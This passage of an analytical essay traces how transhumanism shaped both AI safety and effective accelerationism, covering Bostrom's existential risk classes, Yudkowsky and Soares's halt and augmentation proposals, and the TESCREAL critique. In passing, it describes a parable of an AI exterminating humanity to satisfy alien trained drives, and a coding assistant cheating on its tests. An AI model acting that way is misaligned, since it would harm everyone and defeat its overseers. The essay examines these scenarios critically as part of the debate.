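Yudkowsky sees no point at which this reasoning should stop. How long people can live is a factual question that only experiment can settle. Whether a longer healthy life would be desirable is a moral question, and he answers yes for any length. He defines transhumanism as "loving life without special exceptions and without upper bound".

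This argument does not depend on speed, markets or AI, so a person can accept all of it and still oppose a machine that would kill the people its makers hoped to help. Yudkowsky held both views at once, so the essay is good evidence that he did not give up transhumanism when he became cautious. He posted on the subject again in December 2018, according to *Transhumanism*, an index of posts on LessWrong, the community blog that grew out of his writings.

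Accelerationists can use Yudkowsky's essay too, because he says in it that if a technology can save lives, there is nothing more to ask. That rule gives great force to Max More's reminder that everyone alive is dying of ageing, and Yudkowsky needs his forecast about superintelligence to outweigh it.

### How transhumanism shaped the idea of existential risk

Bostrom built the posthuman goal into the concept that safety advocates use most. His 2002 paper "Existential Risks" sorts the dangers into four classes:

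- **Bangs:** intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster.
- **Crunches:** human life continues, but humanity permanently loses its potential to develop into posthumanity.
- **Shrieks:** some form of posthumanity arrives, but it covers only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses nearly everything that people value.

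Three of the four definitions refer to posthumanity. The crunch is the most revealing, because it can happen without killing anybody. A person content with human life as it is might be pleased to learn that it would continue unchanged for a million years. Bostrom would count that outcome as an existential catastrophe, in the same broad category as extinction.

Some people in the field still think this way. *Varieties of Doom* lists several bad futures, including simply never getting the deathless, abundant society that transhumanists hoped for. It describes LessWrong as driven by "the age-old quest to defeat death".

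But a person can use Bostrom's term without sharing his hopes. In 2013 he replaced the crunch with "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. The new wording doesn't mention the posthuman. Anyone who only wants their children to survive can worry about bangs and ignore the other classes. The definition shows where the idea of existential risk came from and gives transhumanist safety advocates a principled reason for caution, but it is little evidence of what other safety advocates want.

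### The future in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Its thesis is narrower than its title, which sounds like a rejection of superintelligence for all time. *Book Review*, posted on LessWrong, explains that the prediction covers a superintelligence built with roughly today's methods and in roughly today's circumstances. The reviewer agrees, except that he would put "probably" before "dies".

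Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the book's online supplement, where they write that humanity should build superintelligence "someday". They describe themselves as technophiles and hope for a civilisation that includes minds quite unlike human ones, some of them running on computer chips. They say a future locked into the values of 21st-century humans would be "outright dystopian". They also disown the precautionary principle, which Andreessen listed beside existential risk among the ideas he opposes. They argue that the present course will very probably kill everyone, so they do not see themselves as guarding against a remote possibility.

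Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can welcome strange minds without welcoming a first superintelligence regardless of what it wants. They say most possible minds would not value variety or other people's happiness, and that one powerful enough to take everything would use it for its own ends and leave no room for anybody else. They call this a cosmic version of the paradox of tolerance, because people who want a diverse universe cannot safely hand it to a mind that would make it uniform.

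Soares illustrates the point with a parable. An AI engineer decides not to worry because he values complexity and thinks an AI is unlikely to have simple values. The AI then kills humanity, along with the alien civilisations around nearby stars, and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows that satisfy drives it picked up in training. The result is complex, since no two of the puppets' speeches are alike, but nobody is watching and the AI itself never had any feelings. Soares is arguing against the belief that an abstract quality such as complexity is enough to make the future good. The same objection applies to e/acc's founders when they favour whatever captures more energy.

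The parable illustrates the fear but doesn't prove it, because Soares assumes that training produces alien drives. Someone who expects an AI trained on human writing to absorb human values will not accept that premise. The supplement has a different weakness as evidence of what Yudkowsky and Soares want, since people whom critics call Luddites have an obvious motive to say they love technology. But it agrees with what Yudkowsky was writing in 2007, when that motive was weaker.

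### Making people smarter first

Their favourite proposal for what to do during a halt is also transhumanist. They would make some people more intelligent and let them work out how to align a superintelligence. Yudkowsky has summed up his message to humanity as "back off and augment". His interest in enhancement goes back to his 1996 guide, and in December 2002 he wrote that he would like to see research organisations pursue it. He thought this would take at least a hundred million dollars a year and a way around the legal problems with the Food and Drug Administration, the American medicines regulator. He had specialised in AI partly because computers kept getting faster while too few people would support human enhancement.

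In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment is solvable, but today's researchers are not good enough to know when they have solved it. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who reliably mistook a feeling of insight for the ability to turn lead into gold. The alchemists could be wrong for centuries without wiping out humanity. They suggest that people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might learn to catch themselves rationalising, and might stop expecting ideas to work when they won't.

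Many AI researchers would rather give the problem to AI. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem the best human scientists can't would already be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. They argue that augmented humans come "pre-aligned", with essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everybody else, and that other people would have some chance of telling the kind ones from the ruthless ones. Yudkowsky and Soares would still start with visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly and put them in a well-designed institution. They admit that such a group might try to seize power.

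*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* also invites biotechnologists, investors and regulators to get in touch and help with the work, and calls for regulation that favours innovation. Its reading list includes proposals to edit genes in the brains of adults and a 2014 paper by Bostrom and Carl Shulman on embryo selection. The paper says that if smarter people made science and medicine advance much faster, there would be less justification for rushing to build superhuman AI. This partly answers the accelerationists' point that stopping superintelligence would delay every other technology transhumanists hoped for.

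*The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) argues against the idea that enhanced humans would be easier to trust. Humans have selfish drives for power and status, and power tends to corrupt them further. Researchers can pause an AI, copy it, return it to an earlier state and read some of its reasoning, but they can do none of this to a person. Each enhanced person would also be different, so success with one would not guarantee success with the next.

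That criticism assumes a much bigger programme than the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe. The critic imagines genetically selected people with IQs that might reach 300, produced at about $100,000 each. A trillion dollars, roughly what companies spend on data centres, would pay for ten million of them a year, and society would come to depend on their decisions. A small team of people somewhat cleverer than Einstein would be less of a threat, as long as it stayed small.

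A deeper disagreement concerns where human values come from. The critic thinks the moral values people most want AI to have are mainly cultural and linguistic, so an AI can learn them from its training data. Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on the kind of brain humans share, and expect an AI that merely sounds like a person to have very different motives.

Timing is a harder problem for them. The same critic estimates that the technology, including artificial wombs and lab-grown human eggs and sperm, would take 15 to 30 years to develop. The children would then need about 20 years to grow up and some years more to do their work, so the benefits would be 40 to 50 years away. A reader responding to *New cause area human intelligence amplification* similarly objects that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years.

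Enhancing adults would be quicker, but Yudkowsky gave a reason for doubt in 1996, which he called Algernon's Law. It holds that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage, since otherwise evolution would probably have made the change already. The law suggests that easy improvements are rare, but it does not rule out enhancement, because a change that was a disadvantage in prehistory might be harmless now.

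Yudkowsky and Soares accept that augmentation cannot win a race against AI companies. They say the companies have to shut down first, and that a large number of augmented researchers might then need years or decades. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) considers the worry that some augmented people would build dangerous AI themselves, and argues that greater human intelligence would lower the risk overall. Augmented people would be less likely to build such AI if the halt were still in force when they grew up, which is another reason the plan depends on a long halt.

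People who dislike transhumanism have also criticized the plan. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, the philosopher Émile Torres accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding a transhumanist agenda behind their warnings. Thiel, by contrast, complained that Yudkowsky's institute had abandoned that agenda.

### How much of the field still wants a posthuman future

Yudkowsky's hopes are easier to establish than those of the field he helped to create. Rudolf and Florence, who write as insiders, recall that AI safety began on a mailing list whose members were aiming for an intelligence explosion and the colonisation of the universe. Since then, they say, visions of what AI could do for people "have paradoxically shrunk". Those who expect extinction concentrate on preventing it, those who work on policy avoid talk that sounds like science fiction, and recent progress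 has drawn attention to practical research. They think techno-optimism has passed to e/acc, but they find its vision small too, because it seems to stop at billion-dollar start-ups.

Their explanation counts against the charge of betrayal, because people who keep quiet about a goal for tactical reasons may still hold it. But a movement that seldom mentions its goal will recruit people who never shared it. Many safety advocates now want only to avoid being killed, and it would be odd to call them transhumanism's heirs. Others have deliberately left transhumanism. Kaj Sotala, a longtime LessWrong writer, published "Why I no longer identify as transhumanist" on the site in February 2024.

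The remaining transhumanists disagree about what they have lost. In March 2026 Ihor Kendiukhov posted *Requiem for a Transhuman Timeline* on LessWrong, arguing that transhumanists had lost to AI accelerationists, not to conservatives. One reader, whose parents had planned to sign the whole family up for cryonics, replied that a "doom-saturated approach" had made hope very hard to find, and wanted the community to aim at something positive. Another, who had gone into medicine because it was "applied transhumanism", did not much mind losing the slower biological route, because an aligned superintelligence would reach the same destination sooner. This reader put the chance of catastrophe at about 20% but still preferred becoming a vast computational mind to remaining a slightly better human.

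A 2026 transhumanist defence of AI safety compared the field to civil engineering. It argued that working on AI safety doesn't make someone anti-AI, just as making sure bridges don't collapse doesn't make an engineer "anti-bridge". The comparison suits researchers working to make particular AI systems safe, including those inside AI companies. It suits Yudkowsky less well, because his position is like wanting all construction to stop until somebody has worked out a theory of bridges. He would reply that engineers learned their trade partly from collapses, and that nobody would survive an AI catastrophe to learn from it. That is a serious answer, but it gives up the reassuring comparison with ordinary engineering.

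### Whether a halt with no end date still serves the goal

Bostrom's own categories are awkward for safety advocates. One of his examples of a crunch was a misguided world government, or another static social order, that stops technological progress. If governments permanently halted superintelligence, they might prevent a bang by causing a crunch.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, H.F. described a world in which humans remain the dominant intelligent species for more than 10,000 years, nobody develops AI that matches them, and nobody uploads a mind. In January 2024, H.F. added a note saying that permanently stalling technological progress no longer seemed realistic and questioning whether even a long pause in AI development was feasible.

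MIRI demands that AI development stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. The halt would be temporary in principle, but MIRI itself worked on the problem for two decades without success. Somebody would also have to decide whether a proposed solution was good enough, and Yudkowsky and Soares say today's researchers are bad at judging that. Their main answer is augmentation, which could produce people able to end the halt safely.

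A simple calculation shows how much the risk of permanence matters. Let *p* be the chance that a superintelligence built soon would destroy the posthuman future, *q* the chance that one built after a halt would do so, and *r* the chance that the halt never ends. Suppose that only superintelligence can bring about a good posthuman future, and leave aside everyone who dies in the meantime. A halt then improves humanity's chances if

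(1 − *r*)(1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*.

Two people who want the same future can disagree about a halt because they estimate the risks differently. Someone who puts *p* at 90%, and thinks a halt would reduce it to 20%, should support the halt unless the chance that it becomes permanent is above 87.5%. Someone who puts *p* at 20%, like the doctor on LessWrong, and thinks a halt would reduce it to 5%, should reject any halt with more than about a 16% chance of becoming permanent.

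The calculation is biased against a halt in one respect, because superintelligence may not be the only way to become posthuman. Bostrom's example was a government that stopped technological progress in general, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want work on ageing and human intelligence to continue. The doctor on LessWrong thought that people with only slightly augmented brains might have become immortal anyway, though it might have taken much longer. A later generation could also lift a halt that had gone on too long, provided that whoever enforced it let them, whereas nobody could reverse an extinction.

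## The critics' claim that both camps are heirs, and who disowns the name

Some critics think both camps are still transhumanist. In their view, the two camps disagree about AI but want much the same future, and the public should reject that future instead of choosing a side.

The best-known version of this view comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who in 2023 coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven beliefs they treat as one bundle. The first two letters stand for transhumanism and Extropianism. Next come singularitarianism, the expectation that superintelligent machines will soon transform the world, and cosmism, which also holds that humans will merge with machines and redesign whole galaxies. Rationalism here means the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings on how to think better. The last letters stand for effective altruism and for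 longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Torres called transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

Gebru and Torres published their full argument in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces the argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an answer to how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work, became a dominant goal in the field. Gebru and Torres argue that people who held these beliefs started and funded the race to build it. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits, but thinks profit is only part of the explanation.

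They also trace the whole bundle to the early twentieth-century eugenics movement, which is the most disputed link. Julian Huxley, an early user of the word "transhumanism", was a leading eugenicist, but Max More did not take the term from him. More's movement also wanted individuals to choose their own enhancements, whereas many eugenicists wanted the state to decide who could have children.

### An inch apart on a five-foot map

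In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within a week. Many people saw this as a fight between effective altruists and accelerationists. Torres responded in Truthdig with *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. Torres wrote that the two camps would be about an inch apart on a map of ideologies five feet across, and that both would be about three feet from AI ethics, the field that studies harms AI already causes, such as biased algorithms and the exploitation of workers.

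Torres accepts that the camps disagree. Guillaume Verdon puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at "zero or near zero", so he thinks regulation could only delay the benefits. He also wants civilisation to use as much energy as possible, while longtermists want the most total value, which might mean pleasant experiences. But both camps hope to settle space, greatly increase the population and spread consciousness to the stars. Both also fear stagnation, which the effective altruist William MacAskill thinks could make extinction more likely and which Verdon considers "far more dangerous than growth".

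Some of Torres's best evidence comes from safety advocates. Someone on Twitter asked whether there was a form of e/acc for everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance. Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, replied that "the term for that kind of e/acc is 'doomer'". Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in Altman's absence, called himself a doomer who was "basically e/acc on literally everything" except the attempt to build human-level AI.

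Verdon and his e/acc co-founder distinguished themselves from transhumanists by saying they had no special loyalty to biology. Torres objects that this doesn't set them apart, because most transhumanists have none either. Torres is right, since functionalism and uploading were part of transhumanism from the start.

Funding is weaker evidence of a link between the two camps. Peter Thiel is the clearest link, because he paid for some of the earliest AI safety work and later attacked it. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, also cites Thiel's keynote at the 2013 Effective Altruism Summit. Most of the other donations she traces went to the AI safety side. She estimates that funders including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, have put hundreds of millions of dollars into organisations working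 on AI risk. Those grants help explain how AI safety grew but don't tie it to the accelerationists.

The camps have similar hopes for the next million years, but Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen hold nearly opposite views on what governments should do about AI next year. On that question, Torres is much closer to Yudkowsky because, according to Asterisk, Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research.

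### Torres's articles of autumn 2026

Torres returned to the subject in a run of newsletter articles after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought AI risk back into the news. *AI Safety, Explained* (Torres 2026), published on 23 September, gives the fullest argument. It begins with the hope of a posthuman utopia, which would require very powerful technologies. By about 2000, the people who hoped for it had realised that the same technologies could kill everyone. Bill Joy proposed giving up whole fields of research, but that would have meant giving up the utopia as well, so Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky set out to make the technologies safe. Torres argues that, because Bostrom had defined an existential catastrophe to include never reaching the posthuman future, an "aligned" superintelligence is simply one that delivers that future.

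Torres concludes that the aims of AI safety, "as traditionally conceived", are broadly "pro-extinctionist", because posthumans would replace the present human species.

The history is mostly sound, and Bostrom's 2002 classification of risks supports it. The conclusion is much less secure for the field today, because most researchers use "alignment" in a sense unrelated to posthumans. Someone who stops a coding assistant from cheating on its tests is doing alignment work, whatever they think about becoming posthuman. Torres's phrase "as traditionally conceived" limits the charge to the founders, but readers could easily miss this.

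In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (6 October 2026), Torres described the disagreement over whether machines or transformed humans should succeed us as another quarrel inside the movement. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), Torres discussed a post in which Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a success for a "biological bootloader", comparing humanity to the small program that starts a computer.

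In *The Media Is Failing Us* (2 November 2026), Torres asked journalists to learn about these beliefs before giving a platform to people such as Bostrom and Nate Soares. Torres has unusual authority to describe the movement, having belonged to it from 2009 to 2019 and ranked sixth in a 2023 survey of the most prolific writers on existential risk. But a former member can also be too quick to assume that other members shared their beliefs.

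A week later, in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026), Torres welcomed signs that the press was catching up. The New York Times had just reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, spoke enthusiastically to a friend in 2007 about Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. The book had also converted Torres, who later worked as a research assistant on its sequel. Torres also announced plans for an anti-TESCREAL institute that would try to influence young progressives entering Congress.

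During these months Torres used the acronym very broadly. In a post on 15 September, Torres called it "just a name for the Silicon Valley worldview" and defined a TESCREAList as anyone who accepts that worldview. This makes the thesis harder to test, because if TESCREAL means whatever Silicon Valley believes, it is influential there by definition.

Other critics have taken up the idea but not always the acronym. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, reports that some of her colleagues in civil society find the acronym off-putting. She writes of a "cult of AI" and notes that the science writer Adam Becker prefers "the ideology of technological salvation". Wallens (2026), in *Red Lines*, questions whether warnings from AI executives and former employees are a public service, and argues that they conceal reactionary aims.

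### The Antwerp study

Mollie Gleiberman calls effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism" in a paper she wrote as a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp. She argues that transhumanists made their project respectable by presenting it as humanitarian work.

They first presented their technologies as a means of saving lives. In 2002 Yudkowsky's institute asked potential donors, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research to end ageing, argued in 2006 that more than 100,000 people die every day of causes that hardly ever kill the young, so curing ageing would save more lives than any other work. This appeal still sounded like uncritical enthusiasm for technology. According to Gleiberman, talking about danger worked better. If superintelligence is coming and might kill everyone, making it safely becomes a global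 priority, the people who warned about it become the experts, and few people ask whether anybody should build it.

Gleiberman calls this tactic "inoculation", meaning that promoters admit a project's faults early to protect it from attack. She sees the same pattern in "differential development", the policy of slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up those that protect against them. This policy looks like restraint, but it leaves effective altruists to choose which technologies to speed up.

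Gleiberman relies on documents, including archived web pages, Bostrom's papers, published interviews, grant records and OpenAI's tax filings. She also compares the extropians' published goals with the projects that a large effective altruist fund wanted to support in 2022. Some of her best evidence is that Open Philanthropy, a funder known for its interest in safety, also paid for things that transhumanists had long wanted. It gave about $8.3 million to Irina Conboy's research on rejuvenation and nearly $3 million to a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that maps brains, which Gleiberman describes as a first step towards digital minds.

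The documents are weaker evidence of a deliberate strategy. The most important is a 2002 essay by the sociologist James Hughes, who advised transhumanists to win support by rejecting their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots", accepting government action and making sure that new technologies were safe and fairly shared. But Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* came out nine months before the version of Hughes's essay that Gleiberman cites, so Yudkowsky can't have taken up safety because Hughes recommended it. Yudkowsky's later writing about his own mistakes suggests that he was really afraid.

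Gleiberman also wrote that effective altruists thought it wrong-headed to halt or ban work on superintelligence. Yudkowsky had already called for a moratorium when her paper appeared in April 2023. He and Soares still share the goal she described, since they want superintelligence built someday, and Soares wrote in 2018 that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to being wiped out by it. But a group that wants governments to stop AI companies is not promoting the same technologies in any ordinary sense.

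Gleiberman's argument about consequences does not depend on anyone's motives. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 to help make AI safe, and OpenAI later released ChatGPT and set off an industry-wide race to build larger models. She allows that this acceleration may have been unintended, though an accelerationist could still welcome it.

### Shared premises and personal beliefs

Ozy Brennan, replying to Gebru and Torres in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, concedes that the two camps share several premises. Brennan says a medieval peasant learning about American politics would notice that Republicans and Democrats both think citizens should choose their leaders by voting and may criticise those in power. An outsider listening to Yudkowsky and Andreessen would likewise notice that both think human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very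 strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. A name for these premises can help outsiders follow the argument.

Brennan complains that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. The paper encourages this confusion by using "TESCREAList" for anyone who seems to endorse any or all of the seven beliefs. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, joked that he had never met a cosmist but was apparently great friends with them. Globaia, which turned the paper's list of people and organisations into a data file, cautions that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views described.

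Others object to the grouping itself. In a co-written reply, Hughes, whose essay is important to Gleiberman, calls TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory and argues that some of the seven philosophies exclude one another. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* similarly finds that transhumanists may agree on a broad definition but imagine very different futures. That finding is hard to reconcile with Torres's claim that the two camps' visions are more or less identical.

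A category that contains both Yudkowsky and Andreessen also cannot explain why one wants to stop the work that the other wants to speed up. Torres says that they assess the danger differently, which is true, but neither assessment follows from the seven beliefs. People who accept all seven end up on both sides, as do people who accept none. The shared background does explain why both sides expect so much from superintelligence, since a person who thought it impossible would have no reason to fear or welcome it.

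The critics' claim about ancestry is well supported, since AI safety came out of transhumanism and e/acc borrowed from it. Claims about what someone believes now need evidence about that person, and their own words are better evidence than the views of their associates.

Amodei is a useful test, because Torres counts him as a TESCREAList. His interest in Kurzweil in 2007 proves little about his opinions nearly twenty years later, and his recent writing is better evidence. In a passage Torres quotes, Amodei says that uploaded minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations". He also thinks AI might make it possible to raise human intelligence. Both are transhumanist hopes. But Amodei also says that uploading carries risks, and the passage does not support Torres's interpretation that transcendence is the "ultimate end-goal".

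The critics' case is stronger against Altman, who signed up with a company called Nectome to have his brain preserved and digitised. It is weaker against Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong writer who gave up the transhumanist label in 2024. A donor who joined effective altruism to buy malaria nets may never have had an opinion on transhumanism.

### Attacks on transhumanism from several sides

People called heirs to transhumanism often don't want the inheritance, because transhumanism has enemies on the left, on the right and among religious believers.

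In January 2023 Vice reported on a 1990s email to a transhumanist mailing list in which Bostrom wrote that black people were "more stupid" than white people and used a racial slur. Bostrom apologised, but anyone who claims the list as part of their intellectual heritage now has to account for what was posted there too. *Transhumanism is Eugenics for Educated White Liberals* (2023) argues that transhumanism is deeply connected to white supremacy and contempt for disabled people, and criticises Vice for ignoring this connection and treating the list as a mere setting.

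Populist writers object to the movement on other grounds. The journalist Matt Taibbi interviewed the psychiatrist Aaron Kheriaty for Racket News, and quoted Bostrom's 2001 predictions of "personality pills" and lifelong happiness from adjusting the brain's pleasure centres. Kheriaty argued that transhumanism, taken far enough, leaves no human nature or healthy body to serve as a standard. His objection applies equally to accelerationists and to safety advocates who want to enhance human intelligence.

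More replied in *Extropic Thoughts* on 3 September 2025 with a post called "More Misrepresentations of Transhumanism". In its subtitle he says that Taibbi and Kheriaty "get it wrong". He had long made this complaint. In *H+: True Transhumanism*, published by Metanexus in 2009, he argued that the philosopher Don Ihde had failed to deal with "real, existing transhumanist thought", particularly in accusing transhumanists of seeking a paradise. More traced the movement to Francis Bacon and the scientific method, and recalled once suggesting a calendar that began with the publication of Bacon's *Novum Organum*. He has to defend transhumanism so often partly because his idea of it is stricter than that of many of its supporters.

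Religious critics often say that transhumanists are trying to build a god. *A False Account of Transhumanism* (2024), by a Mormon transhumanist, partly agrees, since Mormons and other Christians have long taught that people should come to share in the divine nature. It rejects only the claim that this would mean replacing God or creating a "new cult of digital totalitarianism". *Distorting Transhumanism at Meridian Magazine* (2025), by the same author, answers a religious writer who connected transhumanism with the transgender movement. It accepts that some transhumanists are natural allies of that movement, but says that others have reservations about it and that deeply religious thinkers were among transhumanism's forerunners. Even someone who defends transhumanism may have to explain a lot after using the word.

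### Keeping the goal without the name

Some veteran transhumanists have begun to prefer other names. Prisco writes in *A conversation with Max More* that he is "moving away from the label 'transhumanist' in favor of 'Extropian'". He gives no reason there, but says that he and More remain committed to improving the human condition and to morphological freedom, the right to change one's own body. Prisco welcomed e/acc in 2023, and the name he now prefers is older and narrower, so he is very unlikely to be trying to hide his past.

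The World Transhumanist Association dropped "Transhumanist" from its name, and the Singularity Institute dropped "Singularity". Gleiberman says that people in the field replaced "the Singularity" with terms such as "AGI" to distance themselves somewhat from the movement's fringe rhetoric. The word "transhumanism" does not appear in the headings of Andreessen's manifesto, or in the passages by Amodei about uploads and longer lives that Torres quotes. These examples suggest that the name has become awkward for people in public life, but they are too few to establish that AI companies or safety campaigns avoid it as a rule. Maréchal thinks the stranger beliefs go unmentioned in Washington and Brussels because they seem too bizarre for polite company.

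In Truthdig in October 2025, Torres accused Yudkowsky and Soares of concealing their hopes. But the two men state those hopes openly in the online supplement to their book, which weakens the charge. Still, far fewer people read a supplement than hear a campaign slogan, and some supporters of a campaign against human extinction would be appalled by what the supplement says.

Those supporters can reasonably agree with Yudkowsky for now. A parent who wants her children to grow up as ordinary humans has as much reason as a transhumanist to oppose a machine that would kill them. The alliance would be strained later, when somebody proposed to edit the genes of researchers or to end the halt and build a superintelligence. A campaigner who already expects to support those steps should tell their allies openly. Accelerationists have a similar duty to customers and voters who hear about cures for cancer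 but not about leaving biology behind.

Dropping the name "transhumanist" doesn't change whether people descend from the movement, and they may still share its goal. But it does make it harder to hold them to what the Extropian Principles and the Transhumanist Declaration say about freedom and risk. Calling oneself a transhumanist invites comparison with those founding texts, whose commitments nobody accepts merely by promising longer lives and greater intelligence.

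## What the founding texts say about speed, risk and control

The founding texts warn about the dangers of powerful technologies and of suppressing them, sometimes in the same sentence. Either camp can find lines that support its position, next to lines that support the other. Max More rewrote the Extropian Principles several times before 2003, mostly making them more cautious, and the 2009 Transhumanist Declaration is more cautious than the 1998 draft it grew from.

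### Why "Boundless Expansion" became "Perpetual Progress"

The early Principles were short and immodest. Version 2.01 of August 1992, which the Lifeboat Foundation has reposted, began with Boundless Expansion, which for More meant seeking more intelligence, wisdom and "personal power", an unlimited lifespan, and expansion into the universe with "infinite existence". By version 2.6 of January 1996, More had replaced personal power with "effectiveness" and infinite existence with "advancing without end". The principles of that period were Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order, whose initials spell BEST DO IT SO, according to the Christian Transhumanist Association's *Principles Of Extropy*.

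Accelerationists would find a lot to like in version 2.6. More wrote that extropians favoured "surging ahead" over "ignobly stagnating", and he condemned an "apocalyptic environmentalism" that spread "irresponsible doomsday predictions". He mentioned that some extropians expected a Singularity. He also praised the free market, and thought society was evolving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a system in which independent agents share power.

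But just before the line about surging ahead, More wrote that extropians "favor careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", though they would neither stifle progress nor cringe before the unfamiliar. This call for caution was in the Principles four years before Yudkowsky co-founded his institute, so people frightened of AI cannot have added it later.

More circulated a draft of version 3.0 in September 1998. More (1998) told the Extropians list that one of his aims was to "slightly tone down the style" so that the document felt more sober. In October, More (1998) announced that Open Society had replaced Spontaneous Order. He had been unsure about Spontaneous Order since at least August 1996, when he wrote that deciding what to do about it was delaying the new version and that he had decided to replace it with Self-Ownership.

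In the finished version 3.0, More kept both "surging ahead" and "careful and cautious". He removed the Singularity, the doomsday predictions and the remark about evolving away from democracy. He also added several cautious lines:

- Extropians "do not pursue technological advance for its own sake", but for the good it can do.
- They "steer carefully between complacence and recklessness".
- They are "radical in intent but cautious in approach", because changes to complex systems have unintended consequences.

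In 1996, extropy was defined as a measure of eight things, including energy and growth. In 1998, More removed those two from the definition and added the capacity for improvement. The founders of e/acc judge a civilisation partly by how much energy it captures, which is closer to the 1996 definition.

Some subscribers disliked the new version. In October 2000 one complained that the changes were politically correct and that Perpetual Progress was the opposite of Boundless Expansion. More (2000) replied that the old name had "sounded to many people like growth for growth's sake" and had brought to mind paving over the universe. The new name emphasized improvement. He had some reason to worry about the impression he was making, since The Observer had written in 1995 that extropians celebrated "boundless growth".

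By More's account, then, he was correcting a misunderstanding and had not changed his mind. This is believable for the name, because the 1996 text already included a call for caution, but less convincing for the politics. In *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, a thread on the Extropians list in October 1997, one participant insisted that the Principles had never made libertarianism a defining idea. Yet in version 2.6 More had written that the free market embodied the principle of spontaneous order, and that its prices carried more information than any person or organisation could gather. A reader of that document could reasonably have thought that extropians had to be libertarians.

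Under the broader principle of Open Society, Max More now wrote that people could pursue extropian goals under many kinds of social order, though not theocratic, authoritarian or totalitarian ones. He treated law and government as means to happiness and progress, and favoured whichever laws best served openness and progress at the time. An extropian could support some regulation on those terms. More still had "no use for the technocratic idea of coercive central control by self-proclaimed experts". The 1996 version of that sentence lacked the word "coercive", so he had narrowed his objection from central control in general to control that people have not agreed to.

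### A metaphor in 2003 and a cosmic will in 2022

In *Principles of Extropy*, More (2003) explained that phrases such as "extropy seeks" should not be read literally, because extropy was "not meant as a real entity or force, but only as a metaphor" for everything that helps people to flourish. In this account, only people prefer extropy, not the universe, and they may fail to act on that preference.

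Verdon and bayeslord treat the "will of the universe" more literally, as a physical tendency that people ought to follow. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they also describe e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process". The word "faith" would have bothered More. From 1996 onwards he contrasted optimism with faith, which he defined as confidence that some outside force, such as God or the state, will solve people's problems. He thought faith made people passive and dogmatic.

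The founders of e/acc want to speed the process up rather than just let it happen. More also wanted to speed up evolution, and said so in every version from 1996 to 2003. But he wanted this so that people could escape ageing, stupidity and other limits, and anyone who shares that aim can check at each step whether people are benefiting. Someone guided by the universe's tendency has no such check. The e/acc founders favour decentralised experiment, as the extropians did, but for a different reason.

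More's tone had also cooled by 2003. Extropians had once answered "enough is enough" with "Forward! Upward! Outward!", but practical optimists now said "let's try again with a fresh approach". Extropians had favoured surging ahead, while More now wrote that "humans can surge ahead". His list of technologies he expected to transform life no longer named artificial intelligence, though it did include "intelligent agents".

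More's most important revision concerned coercion. In 1998 he had called it unacceptable, whether for the "good of the whole" or to protect people from themselves. In 2003 he limited this objection to the coercion of "mature, sound minds outside the realm of self-protection". He did not explain how far self-protection extends. It clearly covers a person fighting off an attacker. More did not address whether it also covers a government that stops a company from building a machine that might kill everybody, and the answer matters a great deal to any case for a compulsory halt.

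The passages about coercion mostly concern what people do to themselves. Max More wanted individuals to judge the risks of experimental drugs or implants and to take responsibility for the results. Building superintelligence is different because the people who do it impose the risk on everyone else, so accelerationists cannot simply apply More's defence of self-experimentation to it. They can instead appeal to his general distrust of experts with power, which he kept in every version of his principles.

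### Two tragedies in the Declaration

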